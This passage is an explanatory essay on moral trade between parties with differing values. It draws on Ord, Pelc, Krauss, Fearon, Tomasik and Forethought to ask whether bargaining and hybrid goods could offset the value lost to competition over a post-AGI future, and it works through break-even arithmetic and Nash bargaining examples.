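# Moral trade between holders of different values, and whether it can make up for what competition destroys

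## The question: can trade repay what competition destroys?

Moral trade is exchange between people or groups who disagree about what is good or right. Each side does something that matters more to the other side than to itself, and each thinks the world is better for it. The familiar examples are small, such as friends swapping promises or voters swapping votes. A newer literature, much of it about a future that advanced AI has made enormously rich, applies the idea at the largest scale. Suppose several holders of power, meaning people or groups with real control over how the world uses its resources, divide the future between them. The question is how well that future goes for each of them.

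On one view, holders of different values would fare badly because they would compete. States that fear each other buy weapons whose main use is to counter the other side's weapons. Governments or firms racing for a technology take risks to get there first. Sometimes the parties fight and ruin what they were fighting over. This can happen even if nobody is wicked or stupid, since each party may be right that it would lose out by stopping alone.

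The starkest example of competition destroying value would be the settlement of space. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), argued that a selection effect may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave. Settlers who devote more of their resources to launching the next wave tend to reach empty places first, so after enough waves the frontier belongs to those who devoted the most to expansion, whatever their ancestors wanted. Little might then remain for anything else. *Space races*, a paper on the same problem, leaves open whether even very aggressive settlers would use up most of what they reach. It also points out that Hanson's model has short hops and many generations, which give selection a long time to act, and that long jumps with few generations might lead to different strategies. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post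 on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a contest first for the Earth, then for the solar system, then for the galaxy. It counts a contest for the galaxy as a failure of civilisation, because conflict and squandered resources would follow. Estimates of the waste differ widely. The competitive loss, d, is the fraction of total value that parties destroy or waste because they compete.

A single ruler would have nobody to arm against, so d would be zero. But most people would not be the ruler, and the ruler might care about nothing they care about. The choice is between a gamble on getting everything and a share of what competition leaves.

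### What moral trade is

Defenders of shared power reply that parties with different values can trade as well as compete. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, gives an everyday example. Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops littering. Recycling is a small nuisance to Bob, and he thinks a clean street is well worth it. Annie likewise thinks Bob's recycling is well worth the small nuisance of not littering. Both now think the world is better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

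A moral trade is an exchange that every party prefers to no deal, and that at least one party makes because it improves the world according to that party's moral views. Only one party needs a moral motive, so if Annie paid Bob to recycle and Bob did it for the money, that would be a moral trade too. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) similarly describes cases where at least one participant wants a trade for its moral benefit. In *Ethics trading* (2015), Kaufman describes making such trades himself. He sometimes passes up meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in exchange a vegan friend who misses cheese can have some.

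The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Moral Trade* (2015), defines moral trade a little more narrowly, as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, each may think the world better for it. The broader definition counts this swap as a moral trade, but Ord's does not, because different needs explain it and the directors could agree about ethics completely. The distinction makes little difference here, since the relevant cases all depend on disagreement about values.

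Whether a deal is worth making depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. For Annie and Bob, that is a littered street and Bob's bottles in the wrong bin. Ord calls this the default, and he plots each option on a graph by how good it is on each party's view. Some options look excellent to one party but are worse than the default for the other, who will refuse them, so a deal has to beat the default for both. Between great powers the default may be an arms race or a war, which leaves plenty of room for a better deal. A bad default also gives more bargaining power to whichever party would suffer less if talks broke down, and it gives a ruthless party a reason to make the default worse for the others. Forethought therefore stresses that the result of any bargain depends on how power is distributed at the time and on what would happen if nobody agreed.

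### Linear and satiable values

How much a party can gain from trade depends heavily on how much it wants. Values are satiable if a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy them, and linear if twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Someone who wants a good life for their family and friends has satiable values, at least in that respect. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible has linear values. Linear values can also be selfish, as when someone wants as many copies of themselves as possible.

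When only some of the parties have linear values, they may be able to divide resources in a way that suits everyone very well. Forethought describes a society in which most people have fairly common-sense ideas of a good future and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who hold that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then have a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

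Growth helps for a similar reason. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI could change incentives, considers a thousandfold expansion of resources and notes that, seen from the starting point, the difference between getting 50% and getting 90% of the total is relatively small. Suppose a party's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of its resources. If the total grows from 1 unit to 1,000, half of it gives a satisfaction of about 6.2 and nine tenths gives about 6.8, which is less than 10% more. Fighting for the larger share would be foolish if the fight carried any serious risk. For a party with linear values, however, 900 units are worth 80% more than 500 no matter how rich everyone is, so growth does not soften its demands.

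Linear values are therefore the hard case, and they may also turn out to be the common one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that very rich people would quickly satisfy their satiable wants, so any linear preference they had would then determine most of their spending. The same essay acknowledges great uncertainty about what people will want in the long run, and most people today show little interest in distant galaxies. Still, the accounting below uses the linear case because if trade can make up for the competitive loss there, it can probably do so when values are satiable.

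### Ending a contest, or making more of what is left

Trade can help in two quite different ways, and it is easy to count the same benefit under both.

Moral trade can prevent the loss by replacing the contest. In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity to fight a gun-control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that supports it. The gifts would roughly cancel. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, so they both give to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if they disagree about whose campaigners are more effective. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, the two opposed gifts together are worth as much to each of them as $500 given to their own side alone. Each should then still accept, provided they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as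 much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

Trade can also add value while competition continues to destroy it elsewhere. Parties that want different things can gain from simple swaps. For example, one group may want stars with rocky, habitable planets, or want its resources soon, while another does not care which stars it gets or when. Parties can also produce a hybrid good, a single product that scores well on two or more sets of values. Forethought imagines hedonists, who care only about bliss, alongside people who care mainly about wisdom. Each group on its own might build a society that the other thinks mostly worthless, but together they might build one whose members are both very blissful and very wise. The gains can be large when two sets of values are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both at once.

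A hybrid good such as the wise and blissful society makes the resources that survive an arms race go further, but it does nothing to stop the race. A truce can never give back more than the contest would have wasted, whereas the gain from a hybrid good has no such ceiling and depends on how well the parties' values fit together. The two gains therefore have to be counted separately. From here on, d is the loss that remains after any truces the parties have made, and the gain multiplier, g, is how many times more value a party gets from the remaining resources with trade than without it, judged by its own values.

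### The break-even gain

Suppose N equal parties have linear values, meaning that a tenth of all resources is worth a tenth as much to them as the whole. Each party values a future it rules alone, with nothing wasted, at 1, and a future someone else rules at 0. A 1-in-N chance of ruling alone then has an expected value (probability times value) of 1/N, and a guaranteed 1/N share of the resources is also worth 1/N. Each party should therefore be indifferent between the gamble and the share, as long as nobody wastes anything and nobody trades.

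Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* has a model that behaves in the same way. It estimates how much of the future would go to people with the right values, assuming that most holders of power care little about distant galaxies and that a few rivals want the galaxies for an incompatible purpose. Once there are enough holders of power that the rare types are likely to be among them, adding more brings the actual split closer to the average but does not change the average. If people with the right values are as common as their rivals, say 1 in 10,000 each, they can expect half of the future.

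Competition shrinks each share to (1 − d)/N, and trade multiplies what is left, so that the share is worth g(1 − d)/N. Sharing power is as good as the gamble when this equals 1/N. The N cancels, which leaves the break-even gain:

g = 1/(1 − d)

With ten parties, an intact share is worth 0.10, and the figures come out like this.

| Competitive loss d | Value of one share before trade | Gain multiplier that restores it to 0.10 |
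|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 10 |

The formula and the table follow from the definitions by arithmetic and are not taken from a published source. They include no estimate of what d or g will be.

The required gain rises slowly at first and then steeply as the loss grows. Trade must multiply what remains by 20 to make up for a 95% loss, and by 100 to make up for a 99% loss. Partial truces therefore help most when competition destroys the most. Cutting the loss from 90% to 80% halves the required multiplier from 10 to 5, while cutting it from 20% to 10% only lowers it from 1.25 to about 1.11.

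A perfect truce brings d to zero and each share back to 1/N, which is just the value of the gamble. So for parties with linear values, peace alone can at best make shared power as good as a fair chance of ruling alone. To do better, they have to produce something together that they could not have produced apart. Forethought estimates that hybrid goods could at most roughly double the value two such parties get, if each gets nearly all the value it could want from both parties' resources. That would only make up for a 50% loss. Making up for a 90% loss would take one product that was nearly ideal by ten sets of values at once, or another kind of deal, such as many parties jointly funding something they all value a little.

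The break-even gain changes if the gamble destroys value or the parties are unequal, and either may be the case. If the struggle to become sole ruler destroys a fraction e of the future, the break-even gain falls to (1 − e)/(1 − d); with e at 20% and d at 50%, it is 1.6 instead of 2. A party that has a 30% chance of winning, but would get only a 10% share under an agreement, needs a gain of 3.75 when d is 20%, so it will be harder to persuade to agree.

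Dropping the assumption that values are linear in resources has the largest effect. Suppose ten parties would each be 95% satisfied with a hundredth of all resources. Competition could destroy 90% of the total, and each party would still have its hundredth, and so be 95% satisfied, without any trade. A 1-in-10 chance of controlling everything would give each party only 10% of what it wants in expectation.

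### Whose values do the measuring

Both d and g depend on whose values are used to measure them. A war that destroys cities but spares forests is a heavy loss to most people and perhaps no loss to someone who wanted the land left wild. Two parties may each double what they get by making a hybrid good that a third party, with no power to bargain, considers worthless or even terrible. Each set of values therefore has its own d and g, and the break-even calculation can give a different result for each.

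Ord says moral trade isn't guaranteed to make things better, only to produce an outcome that is better according to the people who made the trade. Forethought goes further and separates how much traders gain by their own values from how good the resulting world is on the correct moral view, if there is one. On this account, the value on the correct view is what ultimately matters, although someone unsure which view is correct has reason to care how much most views gain.

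How far apart the two measures are is disputed. Ord thinks it unlikely that trades which improve the world on most people's moral views would make it worse on the correct one, since our views probably at least cluster near the truth. Forethought starts from the claim that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. If so, views that cluster near the truth could still miss most of what matters, and every party to a deal could honestly report a large gain while the world ended up much less good than it could have been.

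## The philosophical argument that people with different values can both gain

The claim that people can disagree about morality and both gain from a deal rests mostly on examples. In Ord's main example, Victoria and Paul are close friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that work in poor countries, but he usually eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and he thinks animals have no moral importance. Each is frustrated that the other will not make what looks like a small sacrifice. So they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight global poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they ask each other how they are keeping it up.

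Paul would never have given up meat for the animals' sake, but he thinks the inconvenience is well worth it because poor people now get several hundred extra dollars a year as a result. Victoria cares about poverty too, and used to give about $100 a year, but she would not give 1% of her income for that cause alone. She gives that much because the deal with Paul roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering.

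Ord calls this a pure moral trade because both friends think the result is morally better. A trade in which one side only wants money, as when Annie pays Bob to recycle, would be mixed.

### How it differs from ordinary trade

Economists' notion of a preference already covers moral preferences, so Ord treats moral trade as a subcategory of trade. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, finds that it differs from ordinary trade in how the parties regard each other's tastes. If one person likes raspberries and another likes blueberries, each has reason to be glad of the other's taste, because it leaves more of their own favourite berry to swap for. Victoria has no reason to be glad that Paul is indifferent to animals. If he agreed with her, he would give up meat without being asked and she could keep her 1%. On Pelc's account, moral trade can narrow the gap between two people's values,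 but each would still prefer to have no gap.

When a Jewish and a Christian colleague cover each other's shifts on their holy days, both gain morally, but Pelc doesn't count this as moral trade because neither cares how the other keeps those days. Ord's definition is broader. It includes people who share a moral view that gives each of them different aims. If Mary and Susan both believe in putting one's own family first, for example, each aims to help a different family, so they may be able to trade.

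### Where the gains come from

Victoria and Paul gain because each cares much more than the other about one of the two causes. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. Museums and sentimental owners will keep some, but he can collect most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Similarly, if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings and could improve it cheaply, the minority who care a lot could buy a large improvement.

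Even people who agree about what is valuable can trade if they weigh it differently. Pelc's example is the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich countries pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil. Brazilian farmers may value the forest too, but they have less money and more to gain from clearing it. In theory such payments continue until both sides put the same relative value on saving more forest.

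Having similar concerns can make trade harder. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but serve different gods. They have little to offer each other, since no act of worship honours both, while an environmentalist could probably strike a good bargain with either. Pelc describes a related problem in polarised politics. A vegetarian can give up proprietary software for a year in return for an open-source campaigner giving up meat for a year, because neither has strong feelings about the other's cause. Such pairs become rare once every cause belongs to one party or the other.

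Forethought expects several other differences to remain useful however advanced technology becomes. Besides habitable planets, groups may want beautiful regions of space, or resources in a particular place. A group attached to our solar system could give up its claims on distant galaxies to keep it, and a group with no attachment to any location would happily accept. Forethought mostly imagines people making these bargains before anyone has settled these places, so they would be trading claims on resources that nobody can yet reach.

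Groups that differ in how much they value the future can both gain from a trade that works like a loan. Suppose an impatient group, perhaps one that wants to help people now alive, values a unit of resources in a century half as much as a unit today, while a patient group values the two equally. The patient group hands over 1 unit now in return for 1.5 units in a century. The impatient group values that repayment at only 0.75 units today, so it gains 0.25 units by its own valuation, and the patient group gains 0.5.

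Parties can also gain from having different attitudes to risk. Forethought's example of a risk that nobody can remove is that aliens may have already settled some distant galaxy. Suppose a claim yields 100 units if the galaxy is empty and nothing if it is occupied, with even odds. A party with linear values would pay up to 50 for it. Suppose the owner is more cautious, has nothing else, and gets satisfaction equal to the square root of its resources. The claim then gives the owner an expected satisfaction of 5, the average of 10 and 0, which is the same as it would get from 25 certain units. Any price between 25 and 50 leaves both better off. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) points out that such gains disappear once everyone knows the answer, using the example of insurance, which a householder has to buy before lightning strikes. Gains that depend on disagreement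 about the facts are less secure, since Forethought expects parties with superintelligent advisers to disagree less about what will happen.

Sometimes no single option suits both parties, and they have to construct one. Ord describes two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects. Together they would achieve much more, but each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. Suppose each person values working alone at 10, teaming up on their own project at 18, and teaming up on the other's at 9. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 13.5. Even a biased coin is better for both than working alone, as long as each project has more than a 1-in-9 chance. If the same choice came up every week, they could take turns. They could also pick one project and have its owner redirect some charitable donations to the other person's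 cause, which is better for both than the coin in the case Ord illustrates.

### Which moral theories allow it

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, generally do not mind who brings about a good outcome, so Ord thinks moral trade suits them well.

Deontologists, who think morality consists largely of duties and prohibitions, have more reason to hesitate. They will refuse any deal that requires them to break a prohibition, though none of Ord's examples does. A deontologist might also think that not eating meat herself matters far more than persuading others to stop. Ord replies that if she abstains because she thinks it is wrong to make animals suffer, she presumably sees some value in other people not making them suffer. She might also object that Paul's abstinence has no moral worth if he is only keeping a bargain. Ord answers that Victoria's act of persuading him may have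 worth even if his act has none. He adds that societies routinely give people non-moral reasons to behave well, for example by threatening murderers with prison.

Virtue ethicists, who focus on character, might doubt that getting someone else to act compassionately is itself compassionate. Ord appeals to Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if at first they do them for the wrong reasons. Paul's new habit might therefore make him more compassionate in time. This seems the weakest part of the case, because Paul is changing his diet for the sake of poor people, and Ord offers no evidence beyond Aristotle's account of habit that this would teach him compassion for animals.

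### Paying people to do what they should do anyway

One objection is that if Victoria is right that eating meat is wrong, Paul ought to stop without being paid. Krauss (2019) gives the most direct reply in *Moral Market Design*, which proposes a market where people pay others to stop doing legal things that the buyer considers wrong. Because persuasion often fails and the seller has a legal right to carry on, the realistic alternative to paying is that nothing changes. If a meat-eater values eating meat at $50 and a vegetarian would pay $100 to prevent it, any price in between benefits both.

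Krauss adds that such a trade probably improves the world, since one party thinks it does and neither thinks it makes things worse. That inference is weak, because the meat-eater's indifference adds no support to the vegetarian's conviction, and if she is mistaken her money has achieved nothing. Krauss replies that anyone who distrusts moral beliefs that much should also hesitate to act on them outside the market.

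Payment may also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. Ord accepts that someone might take up eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop, and that this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. He does not expect it to make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers that they believed did more harm than good. But some of the harm from a buyer's offer may fall on others. One vegetarian may get a good deal while teaching thousands of other people to hold out for payment.

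### Complicity

Some people think that anyone who trades with wrongdoers shares in the wrong, so a shopper who buys sweatshop goods is guilty of abusing the workers. *Against Market Complicity* rejects this view, arguing that people are not responsible for decisions they have no power to make. By this argument, Victoria is not to blame for what Paul does outside their agreement, but she may still be to blame for what it requires, because she helped choose its terms.

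Ord raises the awkward case of someone who thinks it wrong to tell a lie to prevent suffering, yet permissible to persuade another person to tell it. Many people would regard that as an evasion. Krauss avoids the problem by limiting the market to sellers who are morally indifferent to what they give up, which rules out, for example, paying someone to abandon a religion they believe they must follow. But applied strictly, this limit would also forbid Ord's deal between Rebecca and Christopher, who each think it good to fund their own side on gun control, and many other bargains between people with strong convictions. The limit makes more sense when the seller gets only money than when both sides think the deal does more good than the acts they give up.

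There is a similar dispute about offsetting, where people try to make up for a harm by doing good elsewhere. Ord describes Alex, who wants to fly from Boston to Paris and pays to offset twice the carbon. Ord calls this a kind of trade within one person, between what Alex wants and what he thinks is right. Published critics of offsetting include Chan and Crummett, whose *Moral Indulgences: When Offsetting is Wrong* (2019) is on the reading list in Foerster's *Moral offsetting*. Forethought acknowledges that a person could believe carbon offsets improve the world and still think it wrong to buy them. The objection to offsetting is strongest when a trader does something wrong and offsets it afterwards. It is much weaker against Paul and Victoria's trade, since neither does anything he or she considers wrong as part of the deal.

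### Corrupting moral motives

Pelc notes that moral trade may offend people who feel that principles should not be for sale. In a similar debate about votes, Joseph Bowen, who cites Michael Sandel and Debra Satz as critics of vote selling, argues that selling votes corrupts the value of voting. He thinks swapping votes does not do the same harm as selling them, which turns wealth into political power and can exploit vulnerable people. By the same reasoning, Victoria and Paul's exchange of commitments is less open to this objection than a cash payment between them would be. Ord suggests that a currency people could spend only on moral services might ease the discomfort of trading sacred things for ordinary ones.

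Neither suggestion removes the worry about motives. Paul might come to see vegetarianism as a service he provides in return for something, and lose any chance of caring about it for its own sake. Ord expects habit to have the opposite effect, and philosophical argument cannot settle which effect would be stronger.

### Rewarding bad starting positions

A desperate party may accept a deal that gives nearly all the benefit to the other side. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, describes the standard account, on which exploiters wrong people by taking too large a share of the benefits. Ferguson argues that the unfair division is not the main wrong, and that valid consent is "morally transformative". This helps defend hard bargains between parties who are free to refuse, but leaves open whether someone with no tolerable alternative has validly consented.

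Another defence is that a deal that both sides agree to and benefit from cannot be worse than no deal. *Wage exploitation and the nonworseness claim* attributes this idea partly to confusing which outcome is better with which acts are permissible. An employer might improve a worker's life and still wrong the worker by offering so little. If so, a moral trade could benefit both parties and still be unjust.

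Krauss considers the related danger that rich people would dominate a moral market, and suggests borrowing from quadratic voting, a system in which the total price of a person's votes rises with the square of the number bought. If the first vote costs $1, one person would pay $10,000 for 100 votes, but 101 people buying one vote each could outvote that person for $101 in total. Krauss does not work out how to apply this to moral trades. A fairer price also would not change the starting shares. A party that controls 1% of all resources and doubles their value through trade ends up with only as much as if it had started with 2% and not traded.

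### How far the examples go

The example of Victoria and Paul shows that people who disagree about morality can both gain from a deal. It doesn't show how often such deals are available, because Ord designed the case so that each friend wants something the other can easily give up.

The doubling of Victoria's impact applies only to the animals she spares through her diet, so it doesn't mean that her gain multiplier is 2 either. If sparing those animals were a tenth of all the good she achieves by her own standards, doubling it would raise the total by 10%, before counting the cost of her donations. A gain multiplier of 1.1 would make up for a competitive loss of about 9%.

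Adding up gains across people is harder still. Ord points out that if different moral views put the improvement from trade at different percentages, there is no clear way to average them, and that many theories would not assign a number at all. Forethought suggests measuring each party's gain by the extra resources it would have needed to do equally well without trade. For a party with linear values, this gives the gain multiplier directly. If trade makes 10 units of resources as good as 15, the multiplier is 1.5. Applying this measure still requires data or a model.

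People who favour moral trade disagree widely about how much it could achieve. Pelc calls the potential gains vast. Ord thinks they could be large, since opposed charities spend billions of dollars a year, but doubts that they could match the gains from ordinary trade, partly because it is hard to know whether the other side would have acted anyway. Forethought expects enormous gains in many cases but thinks they are especially unlikely between parties with linear values who care equally about all times. Ord also observes that very little trade today is based on moral differences, and that there is almost no system for arranging it. People may be missing large gains, or most people may find the gains too small to be worth the trouble.

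## Models with a few parties: dividing resources and producing joint goods

Victoria and Paul had little to lose if they failed to agree, since each would have carried on as before. Rival holders of power may fight if they fail to agree, so a deal can also save what the fight would have destroyed. Simple models with two or three parties show how large that saving is, who gets it, and how much the parties can add by producing goods together.

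### Trade that replaces a fight

Wars are costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement the war would produce, without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states nevertheless go to war. He left aside irrational leaders and leaders who let their soldiers and citizens bear the costs, though he thinks both matter in practice.

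In his model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. Fighting also destroys value, c_A for A and c_B for B, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 1. If both states are risk-neutral, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A therefore prefers any peaceful share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Since c_A and c_B are both positive, there are always deals between these two figures that both states prefer to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range.

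He gives the example of two people who can share $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise each can pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting would net each of them $30 on average, so any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off. If they dislike risk, the range is wider.

Now suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, B has a 40% chance, and the fight would destroy 30% of the prize. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to A and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to B. That adds up to 0.70, so a deal saves 0.30. Any split that gives A between 0.42 and 0.72 of the prize leaves both better off than fighting.

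The bargaining range leaves open how the parties split the 0.30. One standard answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. When the parties can transfer value to each other without loss, as they can here, the product is largest when the gains are equal. Each side gains 0.15, so A gets 0.57 and B gets 0.43.

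A's share is slightly less than its 60% chance of winning because A would lose more from the destruction, 0.18 against B's 0.12. In general, a party with probability p of winning gets p(1 − L) + L/2, where L is the fraction the fight would destroy. If the fight would destroy 90%, A gets only 0.51. When a fight would destroy nearly everything, the two parties get almost equal shares, even if one is much more likely to win.

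### Compromise between rival values

Fearon's states want the same territory, but Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) considers rivals who want different things. In its main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. The two sides race to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI capable enough that the winner could impose its values on the whole future. Each side has an even chance of winning and values a win at 100 and a loss at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

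Tomasik imagines that the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. He guesses that both sides might value this compromise at about 60, and each would get that value for certain.

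Both sides gain because neither cares equally about everything it is fighting for. Tomasik draws the possible compromises as a curve that bulges outwards, which means a side loses little by giving up its least important demands. He expects such a bulge whenever two sets of values are not exact opposites. If the curve were a straight line, a guaranteed half would be worth no more to a side than an even chance of everything.

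He also works out a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. On the curve he uses, the ecologists' score is 100 minus one hundredth of the square of the welfarists' score. The Nash solution gives the welfarists about 34, roughly 70% more than they could expect from fighting, and the ecologists about 88, only about 10% more.

Tomasik weights each side by its power, which he measures roughly by its chance of winning an all-out fight. The number of its supporters matters only as far as it affects that chance, and the merit of its views does not matter. He recognises that this offends ordinary ideas of fairness but sees no way around it. Power includes prospects for growth, so he compares a small but growing movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell early. He says he would not settle for too little on behalf of people who want to reduce the suffering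 of wild animals.

How much someone gains from compromise also depends on their attitude to risk. Tomasik describes someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself. She has almost no chance of winning control of the whole future, but a compromise could give her what she wants while taking very little from anyone else. At the other extreme, someone might think that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For that person, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as the whole, so an even chance of getting everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

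Compromise is harder to sustain among three parties than between two. Suppose any two of three equal factions could overpower the third. If they agree to take a third each, two of them can do better by splitting everything between themselves. The one left out can then win over either partner by offering it 60%, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. Tomasik points out that even when each party does better under a bargain than by fighting, the bargain can be unstable, because a subgroup may do better still by breaking away.

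### Why such bargains fail

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, something must stop them from reaching it when they fight. One suggested obstacle is that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon thinks this is possible but rarely the real reason, since rivals could take turns, draw lots or pay compensation. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars between families. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that even an indivisible prize leaves a bargaining range.

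Secrets are a more serious obstacle. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate or hide them. In the 60/40 example, suppose that A believes its chance of winning is 90% and B believes its own is 70%. A will refuse less than 0.63 and B will refuse less than 0.49, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon sees something similar in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more than Russia about how the two armies compared. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it.

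Even without secrets, a deal can fail because one side will later have a reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and enforcement has to solve it.

One form comes from the advantage of striking first. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. In the 60/40 example, suppose striking first raises either side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A would then have an 80% chance, worth 0.56, and B a 60% chance, worth 0.42. A deal has to give each side at least that much, which leaves only 0.02 of the total of 1 to spare. With an advantage of 25 points, the two sides would need 1.05 between them, so no deal could hold without outside enforcement. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause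 wars alone, but thinks they make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals that could last.

Tomasik takes some hope from repeated dealings, in which each side can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. He acknowledges that the race to build the first artificial general intelligence happens only once, although the rivals could cooperate at many steps along the way. Repetition would not help Fearon's gunslingers, because whoever is shot in the back cannot retaliate.

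Another form arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose a territory produces 1 unit of value a year, and both sides value each year's unit 10% less than the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10 units today. B has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only 40% from next year, and a war costs each side 2 units. Fighting now is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to B. From next year, fighting would be worth only 4 − 2 = 2 to B, so A could demand 80% of the territory and B would have to accept. Even if A gave B everything this year, B would get only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 in total, so it attacks now.

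If A could promise B 60% forever, the deal would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, while war now is worth only 5 to B and 1 to A. But A cannot convince B that it won't ask for more once it is stronger. Fearon's declining state fears a later attack less than the peace it will have to accept. So Tomasik's advice that a growing movement hold out for better terms is risky, because its rivals can also see that it is growing and may act while they still have the advantage.

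Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though he does not think this fear alone caused the war.

Concessions can also create a commitment problem by strengthening the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin apparently thought he needed a few tiny Finnish islands to defend Leningrad. Finland refused to give them up because it believed he would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. According to Powell, all these kinds of commitment problem involve large, rapid shifts in power.

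In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon adds that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from 1943 largely because they did not believe any deal with Hitler would be enforceable. He also points out that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is difficult for this kind of explanation to account for. Commitment problems must therefore sometimes be solvable, or become solvable as a war goes on.

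Over very large distances it would also be hard to tell whether anyone had kept a promise. Tomasik estimates that one round of negotiation across the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, would take about 110 million years. He suggests dividing the future among the parties before anyone leaves, or having a mix of factions in every galaxy to keep one another in check. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible and, if that is right, the commitment problem would go away.

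### When one side wants little

Parties can gain far more than a truce would save when one has satiable values and the other has linear values. Forethought gives the example of a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a utilitarian one everywhere else.

Suppose a common-sense group and a utilitarian group share 1,000 galaxies, and the common-sense group owns 90% of each. It cares only about the Milky Way, so it swaps its share of the other 999 galaxies for the utilitarians' 10% of the Milky Way. The common-sense group goes from having 90% of what it wants to having all of it. The utilitarians' holdings rise from the equivalent of 100 galaxies to 999, a gain multiplier of almost 10. If the common-sense group had owned only 10% of each galaxy, it would have gained tenfold, while the utilitarians would have gone from the equivalent of 900 galaxies to 999, a gain of 11%.

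Each side gives up something it hardly values, so they have little to argue about. The gain to the party with linear values depends mainly on how much its partners are willing to sell. If it starts with a fraction s of all resources, trade can increase its holdings by a factor of at most 1/s.

This only works if the satiable party doesn't mind what happens elsewhere. In a summary of Forethought's essay, Will MacAskill describes environmentalists who keep the Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. Environmentalists who wanted every planet left untouched would not accept that, even if they had no use for the other planets.

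The timing of a bargain could matter a great deal, because people may not remain satiable once they are very rich. Forethought points out that Nash bargaining today might give many people most of what they want just by meeting their modest needs. Early bargaining would therefore suit people with linear values best.

Forethought also expects people whose wants level off to trade away most of their resources, partly because they will be less willing to gamble on distant galaxies. People with linear values, who always want more, would then own nearly everything, but their values may differ. Forethought's rough guess implies that if 1 person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, about 1 in 100 people with roughly linear preferences of any kind will be altruistic. On that guess, buying out the people whose wants level off might multiply the altruists' resources by about ten, but 99% of resources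 would still belong to other people with linear preferences.

### Hybrid goods and the limit on what linear parties can gain

Parties with linear values will not give up their claims on resources for so little. They can still gain by producing a hybrid good, but simple arithmetic limits how much.

Suppose N parties have equal shares and linear values. As before, each values the whole future, used entirely as it would like, at 1. Assume also that each sees no value in the others' projects. Working separately, each gets 1/N. If they pool everything to make a hybrid good that achieves a fraction h of each party's maximum, each gets h. The gain multiplier is therefore

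g = h ÷ (1/N) = hN

The compromise between Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists has an h of 0.6 and an N of 2, so g is 1.2.

Pooling is worthwhile only if h is greater than 1/N. Since h cannot be more than 1, g cannot be more than N. For two parties, g is therefore at most 2, which is the doubling that Forethought estimated. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of two people who each control a galaxy, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom.

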